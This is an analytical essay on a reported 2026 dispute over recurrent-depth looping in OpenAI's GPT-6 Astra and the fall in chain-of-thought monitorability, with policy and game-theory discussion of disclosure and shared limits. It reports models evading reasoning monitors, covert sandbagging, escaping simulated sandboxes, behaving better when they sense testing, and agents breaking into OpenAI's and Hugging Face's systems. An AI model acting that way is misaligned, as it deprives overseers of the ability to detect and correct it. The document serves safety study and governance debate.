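OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-known case in which a lab reportedly held back an architectural technique to keep a frontier model's reasoning legible. The public learned about the technique from a leak, so the dispute began before anyone outside the company knew how much Astra used it.

### The leak and the first reactions

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, Amir Efrati's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* in The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, or looping, citing a person with knowledge of its development. The technique had improved the model's performance, but Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking. Efrati wrote that this was not necessarily a significant problem with Astra itself, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were worried about what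 would happen if developers pushed looping much further. According to Kahn in Fortune, OpenAI's researchers said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible.

OpenAI almost certainly knew about the concern. Its researchers had helped write the 2025 appeal by Korbak and colleagues, which cited the same paper on latent reasoning that Efrati connected to Astra. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also promised on the day of the leak to deploy Astra "with additional chain-of-thought monitoring".

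Others shared Greenblatt and Shlegeris's alarm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had expected that advanced AIs would be misaligned but that their written reasoning would contain plenty of evidence of it, and he now feared losing that evidence. A researcher who posts as xuan thought people were overreacting, because looping had been public for years and does much the same thing as adding layers. Xuan promised to reconsider if Astra turned out to run the equivalent of about 100 forward passes before each token.

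About four hours after the story broke, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Larsen called the figure great news because it implied only a minor increase in opaque serial depth.

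Pachocki's figure rules out what people feared most, a model that reasons at length in vectors before writing anything. It narrows down the design much less. If GPT-4 hypothetically had 100 layers, his description would fit both a 200-layer model with no loops and a 50-layer model that ran its whole stack four times.

GPT-4 is also the wrong comparison for explaining why Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would fall within Pachocki's range, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the ratio of Astra's depth to Sol's.

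### What the system card reported

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Six months earlier, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

Its researchers compared monitors that saw only the written reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. In the ordinary tests, Astra performed a task and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The score was the product of two rates:

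$$g^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of real cases the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more but persisted in two tests. In one, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

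Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In another test, the monitors did better because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done. Monitors that saw everything, the kind OpenAI uses in its products, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

OpenAI also measured how well the models could control their written reasoning by having them solve problems while following an instruction about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters. Low scores are reassuring, because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning. Among passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight kinds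 of instruction.

The card also includes tests by UK AISI and OpenAI's own tests of how well Astra behaves:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it could solve half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 tasks | 34 tasks |
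| Misaligned outcomes in workplace tests, without a policy on when to ask the user (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 3.4% |

UK AISI measures the maths problems by how long they take a person. It cautioned that Astra might have seen some of them in training, which would inflate its result of 30.9 minutes. But that result falls within the range of eight minutes to an hour that outside researchers later estimated from other tests. UK AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases.

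In other tests, the model was told to misbehave and avoid detection. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only its reasoning. In tests of sabotage, monitors that also saw its actions caught almost every case, though OpenAI's production system sometimes gave a case too low a priority to alert the security team. Seeing actions helped much less with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. OpenAI concluded that it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably" if Astra tried to sandbag covertly.

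The most reassuring result came from tasks that Astra could not do without writing. Researchers gave it maths problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens and told it to solve them secretly while doing other work. Astra solved some, but a monitor that saw everything always detected this. OpenAI inferred that the danger of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the system card, objects that writing can help with a plan without revealing it. For example, a revolutionary can still note down train times in a notebook that the secret police read. The maths test doesn't answer this objection, because the monitor was checking for irrelevant maths, so any working would have given Astra away.

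OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stressed that its findings on evasion came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was better aligned than Sol. The first point is fair, but monitorability also fell in the ordinary tests. The second point rests partly on simulated coding tasks in which OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's written reasoning, and this evidence is weaker because Astra is harder to monitor. The result of 34 flags for Astra against 73 for Sol would also have occurred if the two models had misbehaved equally often but the monitor had been only 47% as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's.

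Such a large drop in detection would be surprising, and the workplace tests support OpenAI's view because they measured the models' behaviour. But a model might behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

### Pachocki's essay

Pachocki had promised to explain why chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker, and did so on 6 September in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He called such monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment carries over to situations unlike those in training. He wrote that OpenAI had hidden o1-preview's reasoning from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look presentable, and secondarily to stop rivals from copying the model.

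But he also wrote that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons: reasoning is being mixed with supervised messages, as described earlier; models are getting better at reasoning about, and manipulating, their own reasoning; and better pretraining makes them much more capable without writing out their reasoning.

Pachocki did not discuss looping. He hoped researchers could make written reasoning more informative again and combine it with monitors that read activations, but he expected a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

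### Did looping make Astra harder to monitor?

Korbak wrote that OpenAI believed the drop came from "a jump in intelligence", not from architectural changes or direct pressure on the written reasoning. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes were not specifically responsible for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Astra's control had increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Across several generations, control had increased along with the ability to work without written reasoning.

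That statement covers only control. Looping adds computation before each token, so it should mainly affect how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The card does not rule out that the architecture caused the increase in this ability. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had expected even limited looping to make written reasoning less useful to monitors, perhaps much less.

*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but argues that something else must have contributed. It estimates that a model of Astra's general ability would solve maths problems of about five to nine minutes without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI measured 30.9 minutes, between 3.4 and 6.2 times as long. OpenAI had also found in March that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their written reasoning, but it increased Astra's. Looping is one possible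 explanation. Others are accidental pressure on the reasoning during training, or pretraining data that now includes many examples of labs monitoring their models.

A rough calculation shows that looping could be large enough to explain the gap. Arike's estimate, described earlier, was that 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without writing. If $k$ is the increase in depth, the length of task grows by a factor of

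$$k^{\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx k^{2.64}$$

To make up the missing factor of 3.4 to 6.2, Astra would need to be 1.6 to 2.0 times as deep as a comparable model. Pachocki's statement allows for that. But Arike's estimate is uncertain, especially for loops, and the author's forecast of five to nine minutes was informal. On these numbers, looping is a plausible but unproven major cause.

The two explanations also overlap. If the loops helped Astra predict text better, and better prediction made it more capable without writing out its reasoning, then OpenAI's explanation (intelligence) and its critics' explanation (the architecture) would both be correct. The important question is whether a model without loops that predicted text equally well would have been easier to monitor.

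### OpenAI's November study

On 10 November, Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published the broader study of monitorability introduced earlier. Its two indicators are how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it can control one. Either ability can make monitoring fail, because a model that can solve a task without writing out its reasoning may leave nothing to read, and a model that can control its chain of thought may make it misleading.

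Better text prediction and some architectural changes had made models more capable without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase their control over the reasoning they do write. Wang and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as labs scale them up. They acknowledged that these two abilities are imperfect indicators, since neither directly measures how often a monitor catches misbehaviour.

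The study strengthens OpenAI's case in one respect, because if better prediction alone makes models more capable without writing out their reasoning, some of Astra's change would probably have happened without looping. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled further evidence that prediction and this capability improve together, and argued that every frontier lab should publish how the two are related in its own models. But draganover also noted that architectural improvements can add to the effect, which fits the November finding. So architecture does matter for monitorability, however much it contributed to Astra's change.

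A general study can identify what affects monitorability, but not how much each factor contributed to Astra's decline. To measure that, OpenAI would need to train two smaller versions of Astra, one with loops and one without, on the same data until they predicted text equally well. If the looped version could do more without writing out its reasoning, the difference would be due to the design. If not, the loops would matter only because they improve prediction. OpenAI could then put both versions through the same reinforcement learning to see whether looping affects how much control they gain, and test how well monitors detect planted misbehaviour in each.

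### The trend at other labs

The decline extends beyond OpenAI. In December, UK AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor given only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Action-only monitors had improved in Astra's ordinary tests, but the sandbox results mean a lab can't assume that monitoring actions will make up for less informative reasoning. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

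This trend is some evidence for OpenAI's view that capability and training matter a great deal. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Claude models, possibly because Anthropic had accidentally trained on their reasoning, had much more control over it than OpenAI's models had over theirs until Astra caught up. Claude Mythos 5.2's improvement at solving problems without writing fits the same trend. However, outsiders don't know the designs of most of these models, so they can't assume the models lack looping and use them as a comparison group.

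The figures in the September card also don't describe Astra's successors. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

### Did safety shape the design, and was the limit enough?

Safety shaped Astra's architecture only if OpenAI would otherwise have chosen a version with more looping. The reports make this plausible, and Pachocki's figure is consistent with a deliberate limit. But OpenAI could also have limited looping for performance reasons. In *SMELT*'s small-scale test, two loops gave better results than three or four for the same training compute, so a lab with no interest in oversight might also have used few loops. It would be convincing evidence of a safety motive if OpenAI's internal results showed that more loops would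 have improved Astra and a record from the time gave legibility as the reason for rejecting them.

Based on the public evidence, safety probably influenced how much looping OpenAI used, but did not stop it from adopting the technique. Safety appears to have had less influence on the other major architectures.

Whether the limit was enough depends on its purpose. It has so far prevented silent reasoning over long tasks. Astra still has to write to do long, difficult reasoning, and the secret maths test suggests that people can see when it does. But the limit didn't keep Astra as easy to monitor as Sol. If looping was a major cause of that decline, a stricter limit would have helped. If greater capability was the main cause, even a model with no loops would have become harder to monitor, and OpenAI would have needed to change its training or delay the release.

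A limit on depth can't guarantee monitorability, because a better-trained model can do more with the same number of layers. OpenAI seems to recognise this. In the card, it promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. But it gave no number for that limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra already is.

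## Whether one lab can hold back: competition, disclosure and shared limits

OpenAI has promised to limit further losses of monitorability, but that promise will be expensive to keep if a rival sells a better model whose design makes its reasoning unreadable. Whether a lab can hold back alone depends on how much business it would lose to that rival and how much it values readable reasoning for its own purposes.

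### Two labs and one opaque design

Suppose labs A and B can each keep a readable design or switch to an opaque one that performs better. If only one switches, it gains customers worth $a$ and the other loses $\ell$. If both switch, neither takes customers from the other. Any lab that switches also loses $p$, the value of being able to monitor and debug its own models. Each lab also suffers a harm $x$ if the other switches, for example because an incident turns regulators against the whole industry.

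With the invented values $a = \ell = 10$, $p = 3$ and $x = 5$, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | 0, 0 | −15, 7 |
| A switches | 7, −15 | −8, −8 |

If B stays readable, A gets 7 by switching and 0 by staying. If B switches, A loses 8 by switching too and 15 by staying. A therefore switches whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with −8 although both would have preferred 0.

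In general, a lab with a readable rival switches if $a > p$, and a lab with an opaque rival switches if $\ell > p$. Neither condition includes the harm $x$, because a lab cannot avoid it by staying readable. A lab can therefore sincerely fear an industry full of opaque models and still build an opaque model itself.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption | Values | What the labs do |
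|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $a = \ell = 10$, $p = 3$ | Both switch |
| Monitoring is worth more to each lab | $p = 12$ | Both stay readable |
| A lab that switches expects to pay 8 in damages | $p + 8 = 11$ | Both stay readable |
| The opaque design is only slightly better | $a = \ell = 2$ | Both stay readable |
| Leading alone earns little, but falling behind is costly | $a = 2$, $\ell = 10$ | Each does what it expects the other to do |

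The private value of monitoring may grow as labs give agents more authority. OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's, so the company had its own reasons to want the transcripts. But more capable agents also bring in more revenue, which raises $a$ and $\ell$.

Liability is less dependable than it appears in the table. O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. Someone who sues a lab may have to show what its system did and why, and a model that reasons in vectors leaves much less evidence. If only a third of victims could prove their case, expected damages of 8 would fall to about 2.7, and both labs would switch again. Courts could counter this by presuming fault when a lab cannot produce a record of its model's reasoning.

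Light looping saved 7% to 18% of training compute in the best-controlled experiments, which fits the assumption of a small gain. That assumption may not hold for long latent reasoning, because nobody has measured its value at frontier scale. If the gain there turned out to be large, labs would be most tempted to switch to the designs that are hardest to oversee.

In the table's last case, a leading lab might have too few chips to serve many more customers, while a lab that fell behind might lose its investors. Each lab would then hold back if it trusted the other to do so. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe a similar problem. Most frontier developers seem to think monitorability is important, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that its competitors will too.

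Labs also meet again with every generation of models, which can make restraint stable even in the starting case. Suppose each lab values the next generation's payoff at a fraction $\delta$ of the current one's. If A switches, B notices after $k$ generations and then switches for good. Holding back is worthwhile for A if

$$\delta^k \ge \frac{a - p}{a + x} = \frac{7}{15} \approx 0.47$$

With $\delta = 0.8$, restraint holds if B notices within three generations, since $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. With $\delta = 0.6$, B has to notice within one generation. A lab that expects the next generation to decide the contest has a low $\delta$, and may switch no matter how closely its rivals watch.

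The drawback of this kind of deterrence is that B punishes A by building the kind of model both wanted to avoid. A false alarm could also trigger this retaliation. Pachocki said he was trying to prevent this when he responded to the leak about Astra.

### Promises and shared standards

OpenAI's promise depends on the company's restraint and reputation, because outsiders can't check compliance with a limit that has no number. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he thought broader interventions were required, including international coordination to enforce formal safety bars.

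Labs sometimes hold back without an agreement. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. Unlike a slowdown, which a lab can end whenever it likes, giving up a better design puts the lab at a disadvantage for as long as its rivals use that design.

Korbak proposed that several labs jointly commit never to train a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at frontier scale. Korbak, who has since left OpenAI, added that no lab had yet done so. "Recurrent" therefore cannot have included the limited looping attributed to Astra, and a written commitment would have to specify how much looping is too much. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to take on setting up an industry-wide monitorability standard, but warned that it would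 need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) favors architectures that need written reasoning. This preference is already an industry norm, but a weak one, because it applies only "all else equal". The forum relies on its members to apply it and says other considerations may override it, so a lab could adopt an opaque design without clearly violating it. The norm gives labs the least guidance when an opaque design offers a large gain, which is when they most need a rule.

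Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan made a firmer proposal in an essay for the company's DeepMind Institute in September 2026. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, they want developers to commit to transparent architectures, or potentially for governments to require them. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor. This would put the burden of proof on the lab, which has the evidence. But the essay does not bind Google, and no frontier lab has publicly accepted a numerical limit.

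Competition law may complicate any joint promise, since authorities can object when rivals agree not to use a technology. Labs could publish matching commitments separately, or ask a government to set the rule.

### What labs could disclose

Disclosure lets rivals notice a switch sooner. In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that companies report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, including unreleased prototypes. A company could give each figure as a multiple of the depth of some open-weight model. A third party would verify the figures by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims, without seeing the architecture if necessary.

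Companies would also share their evidence about how architecture and training affect monitorability, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets. In one kind of test, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then measure how often monitors catch it. They would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade monitors, because it might otherwise hide how well it can do so.

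Redwood Research also wants each company to publish a policy on architectures that could hide more reasoning, covering how it identifies such designs, what evidence it would need to approve one, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The company would also reveal roughly how much of its research computing power and staff it devotes to these designs. This could warn rivals and the public years before a product appears, whereas companies usually publish a system card with the finished model.

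The weakness is that all of this would be voluntary, and a lab planning to switch architectures has the most reason to refuse. Its refusal would still be informative if its rivals had agreed.

Davies and Bearman's proposal is closer to what labs already publish. They considered 21 possible disclosures and chose five indicators:

- access for qualified outsiders to raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture
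- how easily people can read the reasoning
- whether the reasoning reflects what the model actually computed
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitors
- how much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions

They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each fully reported only the last of these and partly reported the other four.

Davies and Guest's workshop paper from July 2026, also called *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, asked for access to the raw reasoning but not for architectural details. The November version added those details because a model can keep writing a chain of thought while doing more of its reasoning outside it. The authors judged developers much less likely to share architecture specifications, which they scored 2 out of 5 for feasibility, than to give access to the reasoning, which they scored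 4.

AI developers have given outside evaluators confidential access before. In early 2026, they shared internal models and raw reasoning with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, for a risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may give evaluators raw reasoning when a specific safety check justifies it. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to tell outside evaluators about an architecture if the information was highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that such information could easily leak. Under both statements, the lab decides whether to share the information.

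Davies and Bearman let developers choose their own tests, partly to make the indicators harder to game and partly so that labs can use the best methods available. But this means rivals can't easily compare results. If one lab reports that monitors catch 90% of misbehaviour and another reports 80% on a different test, neither learns whether the other is holding back.

Astra shows that disclosure may not be enough. OpenAI reported the decline in monitorability, drew heavy criticism, including from Senator Chris Van Hollen, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman accept that reputational pressure alone may not preserve monitorability. Disclosure could even make matters worse by showing a hesitant lab that its rival had already switched.

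### Audits and the law

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had joined OpenAI, argued during the Astra dispute for laws establishing independent technical assessment of frontier labs. He compared the situation to investors without audited accounts trying to work out public companies' finances by arguing online. Safety-minded experts would examine a lab's architectural decisions and report their candid views to the government and the public. An assessor with legal rights of access could also inspect a lab that did not want to cooperate.

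Financial auditors can check accounts against agreed rules, but AI assessors would have far fewer agreed standards to use. Cotra worries that plans for audits are "putting the cart before the horse". Companies rarely make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Good benchmark scores may only mean that a model learned to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra argues that the evidence itself should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they can't inspect.

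Some claims are easier to audit. An assessor can check whether agents exchange vectors, or calculate a model's depth from its code, without deciding how dangerous the model is. A law could start with these facts and add tests of monitorability as testing methods improve.

Assessors also need time. According to the Astra system card, UK AISI could not finish testing how monitorable the model was as an agent. A government tester can still reveal trends across the industry that no single lab would see. A law could give such a body a minimum testing period and the power to delay a release, but labs would then want a clear standard for when it could use that power.

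The European Union already has a reporting system. The Next Web points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the 2025 request to report monitorability into a filing to the EU's AI Office. The code's safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to file a report that includes a high-level description of the architecture. It also asks them to describe developments that could change the wider risks from AI, such as new architectures that greatly improve efficiency or capability, or a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. Astra's reported looping and its reduced monitorability match these examples.

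Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. But the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their architecture, with some exemptions for open models, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

The system is limited as a way to coordinate labs because the reports go to a regulator and rivals see at most a summary, which does little to reassure them. The rules also mainly cover models on the European market, whereas Redwood Research wants reports on internal prototypes too. The code specifies what developers should report about legibility but sets no minimum level for it.

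### Does disclosure spread the technique?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that publishing frontier methods helps other developers catch up, and that only an extraordinary public interest could justify it. The leak about Astra may also have helped them catch up. Looping was already public, but other labs could now infer that a leading company had found it worth using in a frontier model.

A depth figure reveals much less than a description of the design, because a rival couldn't work out from it whether the lab had used loops or extra layers. A sudden jump in the figure would still suggest that extra depth was worth trying. The proposed report on research spending could reveal more, because it might show which unproven designs a lab was funding. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal involves sharing some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies it.

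A lab could give sensitive details only to an assessor and publish the assessor's conclusions. Cotra's objection to opaque judgements would then apply, since outsiders would have to trust the assessor. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the depth figures and monitoring results but keep the layer plan and training recipe confidential.

### Can a depth limit last?

A lab could stay under a depth limit by exploiting the measure's known gaps, such as parallel computation and shared caches, or by arguing that some intermediate vector counts as readable. A detailed public method for calculating depth would prevent some of this, especially if the assessor applied the same method to open-weight models.

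Progress in training is a more basic problem. Pachocki and colleagues found a link between better pretraining and unwritten reasoning, so a depth limit may be too loose by the next generation of models. It therefore needs to be paired with a measurement of the trained model.

Redwood Research suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning with its overall ability. A new architecture would get a closer look if it raised the first much more than the historical trend would predict from the second. The comparison would be unreliable if a lab made its model perform badly when it couldn't write, so researchers would first train the model to do as well as it could without writing. The comparison would still miss cases where both abilities improved together along the old trend, though the model could do more in secret than before. A commitment would also need a ceiling on how much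 harmful behaviour may escape the monitors, and a public procedure for revising both limits.

### Labs outside the agreement

Every additional lab makes agreement harder. If each of five labs had an independent 80% chance of holding back, all five would do so only about a third of the time. None of the shared statements above commits a Chinese lab, and Davies and Bearman's audit covers only US developers.

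When Chinese labs release their weights, their architectures are nevertheless easier to monitor. Anyone can inspect the design of Kimi K3 and calculate its depth, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for Astra. Members of an agreement would therefore notice soon after release if an open-weight developer adopted long latent reasoning, but they could not make the developer stop, and the developer could not recall weights it had already released.

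Members could agree that their limit would lapse if an outsider released a frontier model above it. This would protect them from falling far behind, but would let one outsider end the agreement. If the outsider's advantage was only a few weeks of progress, members would do better to keep the limit and accept slightly weaker models. Governments could reduce the outsider's gain by requiring monitorability in the products they buy or allow on their markets, though this would not stop people from downloading the outsider's model weights.

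The AI Futures Project has proposed a much more demanding solution. In its *Plan A*, which Cotra (2026) describes in *Total research transparency would be nice*, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together and let each other see all AI research, including architecture designs. If one side objected to the other's work, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Neither country would have to guess whether the other had switched to an opaque design, and they could ban such a design while it was still an experiment. But each would have to give its best techniques to its main rival, and any secret project outside the arrangement could use what both sides had shared.
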